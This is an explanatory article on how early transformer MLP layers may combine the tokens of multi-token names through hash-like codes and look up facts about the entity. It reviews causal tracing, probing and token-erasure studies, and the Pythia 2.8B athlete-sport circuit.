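# Hash-like token combination and lookup in early transformer MLP layers

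## How a transformer reads a name made of several tokens

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a good model puts most of its probability on "basketball", so the link between the man and the sport must be stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that uses those parameters and the network's intermediate results to try to work out what computation a trained network carries out.

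A transformer receives "Michael Jordan" as two tokens, "Michael" and "Jordan". Thousands of other people have each of those names, and neither token alone is enough to identify the sport he played. Yet a few layers into the network, the internal state at "Jordan" already contains facts about him. Researchers call the step that combines the tokens detokenization. One proposal is that the model scrambles the tokens into a nearly unique code for the whole name, as a hash function would, and then uses that code to look up the facts.

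### From two tokens to one vector

A transformer reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 or more. Each token has its own embedding, a vector of numbers that the model looks up in a table. This vector has 2,560 entries in Pythia 2.8B, the open model used in the first serious test of the hashing proposal, and 12,288 in GPT-3.

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds its output to a running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Writing x for that vector, one block of the network computes

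x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and hands x″ to the next block. (Some models, Pythia among them, feed x to both halves at once.) The residual stream does no processing of its own, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress: it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

Only attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads. Each head gives every earlier position a weight, takes a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Some heads put most of their weight on the previous token. Heads can't use information from later positions, so the vector at "Michael" never contains anything about "Jordan". The two halves of the name can first be combined at the last token.

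The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, just under 50,000 per layer in GPT-3. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its own input vector, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The classic choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero; GELU is a similar but smoother curve. The neuron then multiplies its output vector by the resulting number and adds the product to the stream. An output vector can combine several facts. For example, Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, imagine a neuron for Michael Jordan whose output includes directions for basketball, the Chicago Bulls and the number 23. Such facts are the entity's attributes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability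 methods, that many newer models add a gate to the neuron's formula, but the plain version is enough for the argument here.

So what do the MLPs at "Jordan" actually receive? For two-token names in Pythia 2.8B, a team at Google DeepMind found in 2023 that a very simple description nearly suffices. Attention in the first two layers copies the first name over, and the input to the MLPs that do the lookup is close to a sum:

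x(Michael Jordan) = F(Michael) + L(Jordan)

F and L are separate tables with one vector per token (plus a constant that doesn't affect what follows). Their outputs lie in different parts of the space, so adding them preserves the order of the name and keeps "Duncan" the first name distinct from "Duncan" the surname. However, the sum contains nothing specific to the pair.

### How experimenters look inside

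To find out whether a vector holds a given attribute, researchers often train a linear probe on it. For example, they collect the vectors at the last name token for many athletes, fit a linear classifier that predicts the sport, and test it on held-out athletes. High accuracy shows that a linear classifier can read the sport from the vector, but not that the model uses this information. Zhang and colleagues also warn of this limit, and researchers usually combine probing with some kind of intervention to address it.

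Ablation, the crudest intervention, replaces a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input to see what gets worse. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. An experimenter might record an MLP's output at "Jordan", then run the model on "George Brett plays the sport of" and replace the MLP's output at "Brett" with the recorded one. If the answer shifts from baseball towards basketball, the copied activation carried information relevant to the sport.

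A space of 2,560 dimensions has room for only 2,560 directions at exact right angles. A network can represent more features than that by letting them share dimensions (or neurons), which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks that did this, storing features along almost perpendicular directions. Because the directions overlap slightly, one active feature makes others look slightly active too. This interference stays manageable as long as few features are active together, and a nonlinear function can remove much of the remaining noise.

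The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space depends heavily on how far from 90 degrees the angles may be. Sanderson and Sun report a viewer's calculation that GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions could hold well over 40 billion directions if any two may be as close as 85 degrees. If the angles must stay within one degree of 90, the same viewer found no notable gain in the number of directions until the space has more than 250,000 dimensions.

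### The swapped-name problem

A sum of token vectors is a poor starting point for looking up a person. Suppose some later part of the model scores each name for "plays basketball", and suppose the score is linear: a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant, s(x) = w·x + b. Then

s(Michael Jordan) = w·F(Michael) + w·L(Jordan) + b

s(Tim Duncan) = w·F(Tim) + w·L(Duncan) + b

Add the two lines. The total contains one term for each of the four tokens, and 2b. Now swap the surnames and do the same for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The same four terms appear, again with 2b, so

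s(Michael Jordan) + s(Tim Duncan) = s(Michael Duncan) + s(Tim Jordan)

whatever the weights are. Google DeepMind built one of its tests on this identity.

The identity causes a problem if the model accepts a name as a basketball player when its score exceeds a threshold t. Both real players' names pass, so their scores add up to more than 2t. The swapped names' scores have the same sum, so at least one of them must also exceed t.

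Suppose Michael contributes 3 to the score, Jordan 2, Tim 1 and Duncan 4, with b = 0 and a threshold of 4. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both score 5 and pass. Tim Jordan scores 3 and correctly fails, but Michael Duncan scores 7, more than either of the real players. Changing the weights can only move the error around or, at best, give all four names the same score. With Michael at 1, Jordan at 4, Tim at 3 and Duncan at 2, the real players still score 5 each, but Michael Duncan drops to 3 and Tim Jordan rises to 7.

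Is this a real handicap? For a single pair of names, maybe not, since the model may never meet a Tim Jordan. But take a linear score for "is an actor" that accepts Adam Driver and Will Smith. It has to accept either Adam Smith, the economist, or somebody called Will Driver, and with enough overlapping names the harmless way out closes. A hundred first names and a hundred surnames make 10,000 full names, and a linear score on the sum has only 199 independent numbers with which to set all of them. It can still do well on a surname that only one famous person bears. (Layer normalization, which rescales the vector before each layer uses it, makes the identity slightly inexact. Interpretability work commonly leaves it out of the algebra.)

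A single nonlinear step can detect a specific pair of first name and surname. Let is_michael equal 1 when the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and define is_jordan, is_tim and is_duncan likewise. Neuron A, ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1), is then an AND gate that is positive only when the name is Michael Jordan. Neuron B does the same for Tim Duncan.

| Name | A before ReLU | A after | B before ReLU | B after | A + B after |
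|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the ReLU, the identity holds in each neuron's column, and A and B sum to zero for all four names. The ReLU turns each −1 into a 0, and this change alone makes the sum of the two neurons separate the real players from the swapped ones perfectly.

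It took two neurons, though. The derivation applies directly to a single ReLU neuron, because the neuron fires when a linear score passes a threshold. If it fires on both players, it also fires on at least one swapped name. Giving every person their own neuron would solve this but use up neurons very fast. Alternatively, an earlier nonlinear layer could first give every full name its own code, a vector of length 1 whose dot product with any other name's code is at most 0.1 in absolute value. A basketball neuron could then use the sum of Jordan's and Duncan's codes as its input weights. The real players would score at least 0.9 and the swapped names at most 0.2, so any threshold in between would work.

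### What "hash" means here

Programmers call the step that produces such codes a hash function. It takes an input of any length and returns an output of fixed size. The same input always gives the same output, but similar inputs, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Duncan", should give outputs with no visible relation. The function contains no facts about anybody and works just as well on a name nobody has ever had.

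A hash table uses a hash function to decide where to store data. To store Jordan's sport, the program hashes his name, uses the result as a slot number, and puts "basketball" in that slot along with the name. To retrieve the sport, the program hashes the name again, goes to the slot, and checks that the stored name matches. The check is needed because two names sometimes hash to the same slot, which is called a collision. Google DeepMind uses "hash" to mean only the scrambling that a hash function does, while scrambling followed by retrieval resembles a hash table.

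Some of the analogy carries over well. An MLP layer always gives the same output for the same input, and its output has a fixed size. The scrambling needs no knowledge of people, so even an MLP with random weights should do it tolerably, but the facts have to be stored in whatever retrieves them. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) showed that MLPs can do this retrieval by constructing ones that map a set of keys to stored values and proving that the outputs are correct. This doesn't show that training produces anything similar.

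The analogy breaks down at the slots, because a network has no addresses. Every neuron in the retrieving layer takes a dot product with the entire code, many respond to some degree, and the layer sums their outputs. The codes also aren't exactly perpendicular, so small overlaps accumulate. If a neuron's input vector is the plain sum of 500 players' codes, and the codes point in random directions in 2,560 dimensions, the overlaps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.44 to a signal of 1. Training can find better weights than a plain sum and spread the work over many neurons, but a program that opens one slot has no interference of this kind.

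A network also keeps no copy of the name, so it cannot detect that an entry is missing. An unknown name still gets a code, and the lookup still produces an output. A static function, a data structure that saves space by not storing its keys, likewise returns an arbitrary value for a key outside its set, so it is arguably a closer analogy than a hash table. Each MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the scrambled code does not replace the original sum, and later layers can use either.

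Some evidence from trained models counts against the view that early MLPs work strictly like lookup tables. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) scaled the output of one early MLP in Llama 2 up and down while the model was reassembling split words. The quality of the result changed smoothly, with no threshold, and they conclude that the MLP does not perform a discrete retrieval. This conclusion seems a bit hasty, because scaling the output changes how much of the retrieved vector reaches later layers, which could have a smooth effect even if the retrieval itself were all-or-nothing.

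Google DeepMind compared two accounts of the early MLPs. Under single-step detokenization, many individual neurons each detect combinations of name tokens and write out all the entity's facts, with no intermediate stage. Under hash and lookup, the early MLPs first turn the summed tokens into a near-orthogonal code for each name, and later MLPs map that code to attributes. The team deliberately stated both in a strong form to get falsifiable predictions, and did not expect either to be exactly true.

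## Evidence that entity knowledge gathers on a name's last token

Single-step detokenization and hash-and-lookup are rival accounts of the same processing stage, in which early MLPs write facts about an entity onto the last token of its name. The experiments from 2022 to 2024 that located this stage are now dated because they used small models several generations behind today's. Tests from 2025 and 2026 have checked how far the findings carry over to newer models.

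*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) provided the first evidence, using a method called causal tracing. The method adds noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Space Needle", then restores one internal state at a time to measure how much each helps recover the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP states at the subject's last token helped much more than restoring attention states there (6.6 percentage points at the peak, against 1.6).

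### Facts build up at the last token

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines what the vector at a name's last token contains in GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). The study used about 1,200 prompts for each model, all of which that model completed correctly.

They measure the attributes rate, which is the share of the vector's 50 top tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning the entity. To find the top tokens, they multiply the vector by the matrix that the model normally uses after its last layer to give every token in the vocabulary a probability, and keep the 50 most probable. They split the Wikipedia paragraphs into tokens and remove common words and very short fragments, which leaves about 1,100 tokens per entity. Fifty tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would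 score about 2%.

At the last token of the name, the rate climbs through the layers to almost 50% in both models. In the middle and upper layers, it is far higher at this token than at the other measured positions. For the hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2's top tokens at layer 25 are mostly ones such as "Jr", "Sr" and "era". By layer 35, they include "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers".

Most of the facts were missing from the token embeddings. The best single embedding in each name scored 19.3% on average in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J, and these scores favor the embeddings because the best token was picked for each name after the fact. The average of a name's embeddings, the closest measure here to a plain sum of tokens, scored only 4.1% and 11.5%. Some of the gap may come from the measure, since reading a vector through the output matrix works badly in early layers. Geva and colleagues acknowledge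 this, but point out that the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

To find which components add the related words, the researchers zeroed the updates of ten consecutive layers at the last token and measured the rate again at layer 40 of GPT-2. Zeroing the early MLP updates cut the rate by about 88% on average, while zeroing the attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

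The attention figure seems surprisingly small, since only attention can bring information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". But later attention layers could still bring in the missing tokens, and some last tokens are enough on their own to produce many related words. The attributes rate therefore doesn't show how much of the enrichment depends on the combination of tokens, which is what matters for hashing. Zeroing ten MLPs at once is also a drastic intervention, so some of the 88% may be general damage.

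The measure is loose in another way. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so they seem to reflect related topics more than facts about him. The answer to the prompt often isn't near the top either. When an attention layer delivered the right answer to the end of the prompt, that answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the name vector's list.

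More direct evidence that GPT-2 uses this vector comes from Geva and colleagues, who blocked attention from the end of the prompt to every token of the name except one. The probability of the right answer usually stayed the same when they left the last token open, but typically fell by 50% to 100% when they left an earlier one open instead. Google DeepMind's later study of athletes and their sports pointed to the same position.

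Some of the knowledge comes from attention heads rather than early MLPs. When attention delivered the answer, the parameters of some attention head already linked one of the name's tokens to that answer in 30% of cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J.

### Other kinds of model

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* The GPT models and most of the Llama models matched the earlier findings. In Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention at the last token seemed to matter at least as much as the MLPs.

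Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers, but their results are less clear-cut. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, they identified the attention layers where the effect was most concentrated and held them at their corrupted values. This reduced the benefit of restoring the subject by only 8%, while doing the same to the corresponding MLPs reduced it by 84%. They attribute the difference to attention's ability to route information around a blocked layer. Early attention may instead gather the tokens of the name while the MLPs supply the facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) offers this kind of explanation for GPT-J, which also shows a strong early attention effect at the last subject token, and it seems at least as plausible for Qwen.

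All these models use one-way attention, so we would expect knowledge to gather on the last token, which is the first one that can receive information from the whole name. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) tested models without this restriction. A masked diffusion model fills in hidden tokens over several rounds, and every position can draw on the entire text, so "Michael" can receive information from "Jordan" too. Causal tracing still pointed to early MLPs at the subject's last token, although the peaks were weaker and more spread out. One of their two main diffusion models, Dream, started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and may have inherited the pattern. The other, LLaDA, was trained from scratch, so one-way attention can't be the whole reason facts gather at the end of a name.

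### A long name resolves in stages

The attributes rate is least reliable in the earliest layers, where the tokens should be combining. For these layers, *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to put the vectors into words. The prompt gave three examples of an entity followed by a short description, and ended with the placeholder "x". *Patchscopes* ran a name through the model, copied the vector at the name's last token from one layer, pasted it over the placeholder's vector at the same layer, and let the model write a description.

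With "Diana, Princess of Wales" as the name, the chatbot Vicuna 13B produced the following:

| Layer | What the generated text describes | Part of the name it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | A country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | A title held by queens, sovereign or consort | Princess of Wales, loosely |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife | Princess of Wales |
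| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates and marriage | Diana, Princess of Wales |

The description comes to reflect the name from right to left. Ghandeharioun and colleagues saw most names resolve gradually in a similar way. They also compared generated descriptions of 200 very popular and 200 obscure entities with Wikipedia's descriptions. The overlap grew over roughly the first five layers and then slowly declined, and it was much lower for the obscure entities. Busigin and Pinter likewise found that words split into more pieces take more layers to reassemble.

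In Diana's case, the model passes through "Wales" and "Princess of Wales", both of which it has facts about. A hash of the full name would need no meaningful intermediate results, so this is at most evidence against the idea that the model hashes a long name in one step. Each intermediate name could still have its own code and its own lookup.

The layers after the patch can add information that was not in the copied vector, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is a serious problem. On questions about entities' attributes, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 38% with Patchscopes and 64% when it read the original text and the question. In tests where the describing model had knowledge that the inspected model lacked, the descriptions often came from the describing model's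 own knowledge. The sixth-layer vector is enough to identify Diana, but her dates and marriage may come from the layers after the patch.

### The tokens of the name fade

While facts accumulate at the last token, the name's own tokens become harder to read there. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each probe took the vector at one position and predicted either the token at that position or a nearby one. For example, given the vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars", one probe should predict "Wars" and another "Star".

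On general text, the probes' accuracy declines gradually through the layers. At the last token of a multi-token name, it drops sharply in the early layers, for both the current token and the preceding ones. The first and middle tokens of names don't show this drop. Accuracy also drops sharply at the last token of ordinary words that span several tokens, such as "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into four. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure.

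A shortage of names in the probes' training data doesn't seem to explain the drop in accuracy on the last token, because accuracy should then also have collapsed on the first and middle tokens, and it didn't. When the subject was a single token, the probes recovered the previous token almost perfectly, so the drop seems to depend on the model having several tokens to combine.

We'd expect erasure if a new code for the whole name replaced its parts, but hashing alone doesn't predict it, since a scrambled code would normally sit alongside the original tokens. To make those tokens unreadable, some layer must also write a vector that cancels them or is large enough to obscure them. A model with no scrambled code could do this equally well. For example, under single-step detokenization, a neuron that detects "Star Wars" could write the film's attributes and subtract the two tokens in the same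 step.

Invented names would better test whether the hashing step also removes information about the individual tokens. If it does, that information should fade for invented names too, whereas if neurons tuned to known entities remove it, it should mostly remain. Feucht and colleagues analyzed only known entities, and list fictional towns and people who aren't famous as an open question.

Erasure is also an unreliable way to identify individual words. A score based on the drop between layers 1 and 9 was used to find sequences in 500 Wikipedia articles that each model might treat as units. For Llama 2, this yielded about 1,800 sequences, 45% of which were multi-token words or named entities, but it missed more than 98% of those in the text. For Llama 3, only 5% of about 900 sequences were words or entities, although some of the others were plausible longer phrases such as "gold medalists".

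The term "erasure" is also a bit strong. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely leave different vectors at the last token, and reports no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. The information about the tokens must therefore survive in some form, even where a linear probe can't read it. But the paper's algorithm for recovering a prompt needs the vectors at every position, as does the method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026).

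### Recovering a name from one vector

In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (October 2025), Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski tried to regenerate a full name from its last token's vector alone. They fed this vector back into the model as if it were an input embedding, together with a second vector trained to act as the instruction "write out the name". They kept the model's own parameters fixed. The names came from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of sentences with the names marked. Their median length is three tokens, but some have 8 or even 12.

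The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, reproduced 64%, or 93% when it also had the sentence containing the name. As a control, Morand and colleagues replaced the names with random three-token sequences from the same text. Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of these without the sentence and 19% with it, so it processes names differently in some way.

One-token names are easy but make up only 13% of the test set, so they don't explain the 65%. Even if a model got all of them right, it must also have reproduced about 60% of the longer names. When Morand and colleagues sorted the names by both length and frequency in the Pile, a large collection of training text, frequency mattered more than length, though common names also tend to be shorter. For a frequent name, the last token's vector in the middle layers is often enough to reproduce the whole name.

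Some of this success is guesswork. Phi-2 got 33% of the names right from the raw embedding of the last token, before any layer had run. That embedding contains nothing about the earlier tokens, so the model can only supply a likely beginning, such as "Eiffel" for "Tower". The layers up to the middle of the network therefore raise the rate from 33% to 64%. Averaging the embeddings of all the name's tokens gave 51%. The average includes every token but not their order, and "ITALY" came out as "YALIT".

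The last token's vector usually identifies a common name well enough for the model to spell it, but for rarer names part of the spelling is often missing or unusable. The 93% figure is consistent with this, because when the model can see the sentence, it only has to find the right words and copy them. Lack of room in the vector doesn't explain the trouble with rarer names, since Morand and colleagues could train a single vector to make the model write almost any name of reasonable length.

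The mistakes suggest that the vectors preserve facts about an entity better than the spelling of its name. At layer 15, Phi-2 turned "Rangoon" into "Yangon", which is the same city, and "Roberto Mancini" into "Carlo Mazzone", another man from Italian football. When Morand and colleagues averaged the vectors over all of a name's tokens, Phi-2 could regenerate the name more often. But a linear map from landmarks to their countries, which reached 74% exact matches after training on just 50 examples, worked less well on the averaged vectors than on the last token's vector.

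Morand and colleagues zeroed single attention and MLP blocks and found that, outside the first layer, this hardly changed the vector at the end of a name. This result fits poorly with the earlier work on GPT-2, but Geva and colleagues had zeroed ten layers at a time, so the most likely explanation is that many layers share the work and can compensate for one another. Morand and colleagues conclude that there is no clear point at which the representation of an entity is complete, whereas in the strict form of hash and lookup, one set of layers finishes the code before the next set uses it. However, they measured only the overall similarity between vectors, which could stay high even if a single attribute, such as an athlete's sport, had disappeared.

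## Athletes and their sports in Pythia 2.8B: isolating the lookup

Many layers seem to share the work of recalling a fact, which makes it hard to study any one of them. One way around this is to remove the parts of the model that aren't needed to recall it. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this for athletes' sports, reducing the 32 layers of Pythia 2.8B to five MLPs that take in a sum of two token vectors and produce an athlete's sport.

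### The task

Each prompt contained one worked example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by an unfinished line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The athletes all played baseball, basketball or American football. The example used golf to avoid biasing the model towards one of these three sports. Without an example, Pythia often gave a high probability to "his/her" as the next word. Researchers at Google DeepMind think the example mainly raises the scores of all sports and leaves the lookup unchanged.

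Sports suited the purpose because each sport has hundreds of athletes. Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model that could give the correct sport for a large number of them.

The team took several thousand athletes from Wikidata, a public database, and kept the 1,500 for whom Pythia put more than 50% probability on the right sport. This filter introduces some bias because it can keep lucky guesses. If Pythia guessed at random for 1,000 athletes it had never learned about, roughly 333 guesses would be right, and a filter that checked only the top answer would keep them all. The 50% threshold removes many of these, since the probability tends to be spread across sports when Pythia is guessing. The filter also guarantees that the full model scores 100% on the remaining athletes, so the later accuracies measure how much of this performance remains after each cut, not how often Pythia recalls an athlete's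 sport in general.

### Working back from the answer

The team first looked for the components that directly produce the answer, using a narrow form of activation patching. They took one component's output at the last position of a prompt about an athlete in another sport and substituted it into the original run only where the model computes its final scores, so no other component received the change. If the gap between the two sports' scores shrank, the component's original output had been directly raising the correct sport's score relative to the other's.

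Only a few components had much effect, including six attention heads. From the end of the prompt, these heads mostly attend to the last token of the athlete's name. Their output already favors the right sport, so the vector they read from that token must contain the sport.

Five of the six heads depend heavily on the sixth, L16H20 (layer 16, head 20, counting from zero). At the end of the prompt, this head reads from the name's last token and writes the sport directly into the answer. It also attends from the name's last token to itself and adds an output there, which the other five heads carry to the end of the prompt. L16H20's input comes mostly from earlier MLPs at the name's last token.

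### A probe made from the model's weights

When a head puts all its attention on one position, it multiplies the vector x at that position by a fixed matrix W and adds the result to the stream. The model's output matrix then scores each sport by taking a dot product with a fixed vector u for that sport. Leaving layer normalization aside, the two steps combine into one:

score(sport) = u(sport) · Wx = (Wᵀu(sport)) · x

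This is a linear probe with three classes, and all its directions come from Pythia's weights. The team only had to estimate a constant for each sport, which they set by subtracting the average of x before applying the probe.

They then replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with this probe, applied to the last token of the name. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98%, partly because L16H20 sometimes attends to an earlier token of the name, while the probe always uses the last one. They guess that four tokens of a five-token name are sometimes enough to identify the athlete, so the lookup happens before the name ends.

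For much of the project, the team used a trained probe instead. A trained probe has 2,560 weights per sport, and there are only 1,500 athletes. A linear classifier with more dimensions than examples can normally fit any assignment of sports to athletes, even a random one. Testing on held-out athletes guards against this, but the athletes used for training can't then be used for other tests. The L16H20 probe also uses the directions by which the model turns the vector into an answer, which a trained probe may not.

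The athletes did influence the L16H20 probe in one way, because the team picked this head out of about a thousand by measuring its effect on the athlete prompts. However, choosing one head allows far less overfitting than training thousands of weights.

The same probe works on earlier layers. The vector that enters layer 16 is the vector after layer 6 plus the outputs of layers 7 to 15. Applying the probe after layer 6, with the average vector at that layer subtracted, therefore has the same effect as replacing each of those later outputs with its average. The probe reached about 90% accuracy after layer 6 and had largely leveled off by layer 8.

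This seems to conflict with the finding that MLPs 8, 11 and 13 strongly affect what L16H20 reads. The team attributes that effect to these MLPs amplifying a signal that earlier ones have already produced. Amplification makes the right sport more probable but rarely changes which sport ranks first, so the team measured accuracy here.

### Removing the context and later attention

The full prompt includes the golf example before the athlete's name, so Pythia might look up the sport only because the earlier text suggests it will be needed. To check, the team ran the model on the name alone, preceded only by a start-of-text marker. The probe did slightly worse but could still read the sport fairly accurately from an early layer. Pythia therefore looks up the sport when it processes the name, even if the preceding text gives no reason to. Nanda and colleagues call the resulting vector a multi-token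 embedding because it represents the whole person, just as an ordinary embedding represents a token.

A lookup that doesn't use context can't distinguish two famous people called Michael Jordan. The team guesses that the model either ignores the less famous one or retrieves a mixture of facts about both and later uses the surrounding text to separate them.

Next, they replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average. This also had little effect on accuracy, but ablating the attention in layer 0 or layer 1 had a catastrophic effect. In Pythia, attention brings the parts of a name together almost entirely in the first two layers. The earlier experiments on GPT-2 had left the timing unclear, because zeroing early attention there did surprisingly little harm.

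With both cuts in place, the probe was still right for 85% of the athletes after layer 6. The computation between layer 2 and that point is now just a stack of MLPs, each adding its output to the vector at a single token.

### Turning the first two layers into a sum

The first two layers each contain attention and an MLP. Pythia feeds the same vector to both parts of a layer in parallel, so MLP 0 receives only the current token's embedding, and its output for "Jordan" is always the same. A second embedding table, with one vector per token, could therefore replace MLP 0 without changing the model's output.

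MLP 1 is a bigger problem for the simple-sum picture, because attention has already copied information about "Michael" to "Jordan" by then, so MLP 1 could begin to combine the two names. Replacing its output with the average lowered the accuracy after layer 6 from 85% to 81%. Google DeepMind treats this as a small drop and leaves MLP 1 out, but it is about one in twenty of the athletes that the reduced model would otherwise get right. Some of the lookup may therefore start in MLP 1.

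Attention could also add something specific to the pair, because the weight that a head at "Jordan" gives to "Michael" depends on both tokens. For athletes whose names have exactly two tokens, the team removed this possibility by fixing every head's weights at their average. Each head then applies the same linear map to every name. Let E(t) be the embedding of token t and M(t) the output of MLP 0 for it, and let A₀ and A₁ be the combined maps of the heads in layers 0 and 1. The two tables from the introduction to this subject are then

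L(Jordan) = E(Jordan) + M(Jordan)

F(Michael) = A₀E(Michael) + A₁(E(Michael) + M(Michael))

and the input to MLP 2 is F(Michael) + L(Jordan), plus a constant that comes from the start marker. Fixing the weights had little effect on accuracy beyond the cost of removing MLP 1.

### The effective model

The remaining effective model consists of MLPs 2 to 6, with the sum as input and the three-way probe as output. Google DeepMind reports that it was right 86% of the time on a filtered set of two-token names. This figure is higher than the 81% above because it covers a different set of athletes.

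| What the team had simplified | Accuracy after layer 6 | Accuracy at or just before layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 onwards replaced with the probe | about 90% | 98% |
| Also no preceding text, and average attention from layer 2 | 85% | 94% |
| Also average output for MLP 1 | 81% | 90% |
| Two-token names, with the input as a literal sum | 86% | – |

The sum contains nothing specific to the pair of names, so any recognition of "Michael Jordan" as a particular person in this model has to happen inside the five MLPs. That makes them a good place to test single-step detokenization against hash and lookup.

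The 86% accuracy should be compared with a higher baseline than the 33% that random guessing among three sports would give. Some surnames strongly suggest one famous athlete, and a trained probe can beat chance on the token embeddings alone. The five MLPs account only for the accuracy beyond what the separate tokens supply.

The team also chose layer 6 as the endpoint partly for convenience. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly as they included more layers, with diminishing returns from about layer 5, and they say they could have chosen almost any endpoint between layers 4 and 15. Stopping early lowers accuracy by eight or nine percentage points, as the second column of numbers shows. So the later MLPs correct the answer for some athletes, as well as increasing confidence in answers that were already right.

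The result may also depend on what replaces the missing parts of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested three published circuits (parts of a network that carry out a particular task), including the one for athletes. They found that a circuit's score can change greatly with the method of ablation. Their main example was a GPT-2 circuit that completes a sentence with the right person's name. It tended to score lower when values from other prompts replaced the rest of the model than when averages did, and they report that the other circuits are similarly sensitive. The athlete study mostly used averages, which favor no particular sport. Values from a baseball player's prompt could push the answer towards baseball, and the five MLPs might then do worse.

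AutoCircuit's *Sports players official*, a code version of the circuit from the same researchers' software library, notes that its exact connections are somewhat ambiguous because the original study focused on probing.

### Longer names, other facts and other models

Most names are not two tokens long. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used Pythia's tokenizer on a collection of places and historical figures and found a median of three tokens per name. AutoCircuit chose athletes with three-token names because there were more of them, and kept a coarser version of the first two layers. Google DeepMind suspects a sum with one table per position would also work for longer names, but did not test this. A phrase like "Diana, Princess of Wales", which seemed to resolve in several stages in Vicuna, may well need more than a sum followed by five MLPs.

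The experiment also covers a single attribute with three possible values. Nanda and colleagues expect the same result wherever a model recognizes an entity and recalls something about it, but not for questions that chain several facts. They also note that 1,500 facts about athletes' sports are few compared with the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five MLPs. Pythia presumably uses the same neurons for many other facts, so a description that fits the athletes could miss most of what these layers do.

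There is some evidence that the location carries over to other models. Busigin and Pinter found through interventions that detokenization of split words happens mainly in the early layers of every architecture they tested. But reassembling a word is easier than recalling a person's sport, and their result doesn't show that the input arrives as a sum. Nanda later commented that little work had built on the project, apart from a few scattered examples.

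### Do early layers use only nearby text?

The text before an athlete's name hardly mattered. If early layers mainly assemble words and names, the vector at any token in ordinary text should also depend only on the last few tokens.

To test this, Nanda and colleagues ran Pythia 2.8B on passages from the Pile and recorded the vectors at sampled tokens in every layer. They then ran the model on the same token with only zero to nine of the tokens before it, and compared the two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Vectors at different tokens share a large component that would make almost any two look similar, so the team subtracted the average first.

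With some nearby text left in, the similarity after layer 0 was above 0.9 but often below 0.95. The square of the similarity is a better guide to the damage. If a vector held 100 independent pieces of information of equal size, a similarity of 0.9 would mean the two versions had only about 81 in common. More distant text therefore has some influence from the first layer.

Google DeepMind found much lower similarity, even after layer 0, when the model received only the current token than when it received the five most recent tokens. This shows that early layers bring in information from nearby tokens, so the similarity isn't high only because those layers have barely changed the token's own embedding.

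The similarity then declined gradually until about layer 10, where it roughly leveled off. The team describes this as a soft specialization in local text. Even that may overstate the specialization, since the decline shows no point at which Pythia switches from processing nearby tokens to processing distant ones. More distant text continues to gain influence during layers 2 to 6, the same layers that look up an athlete's sport.

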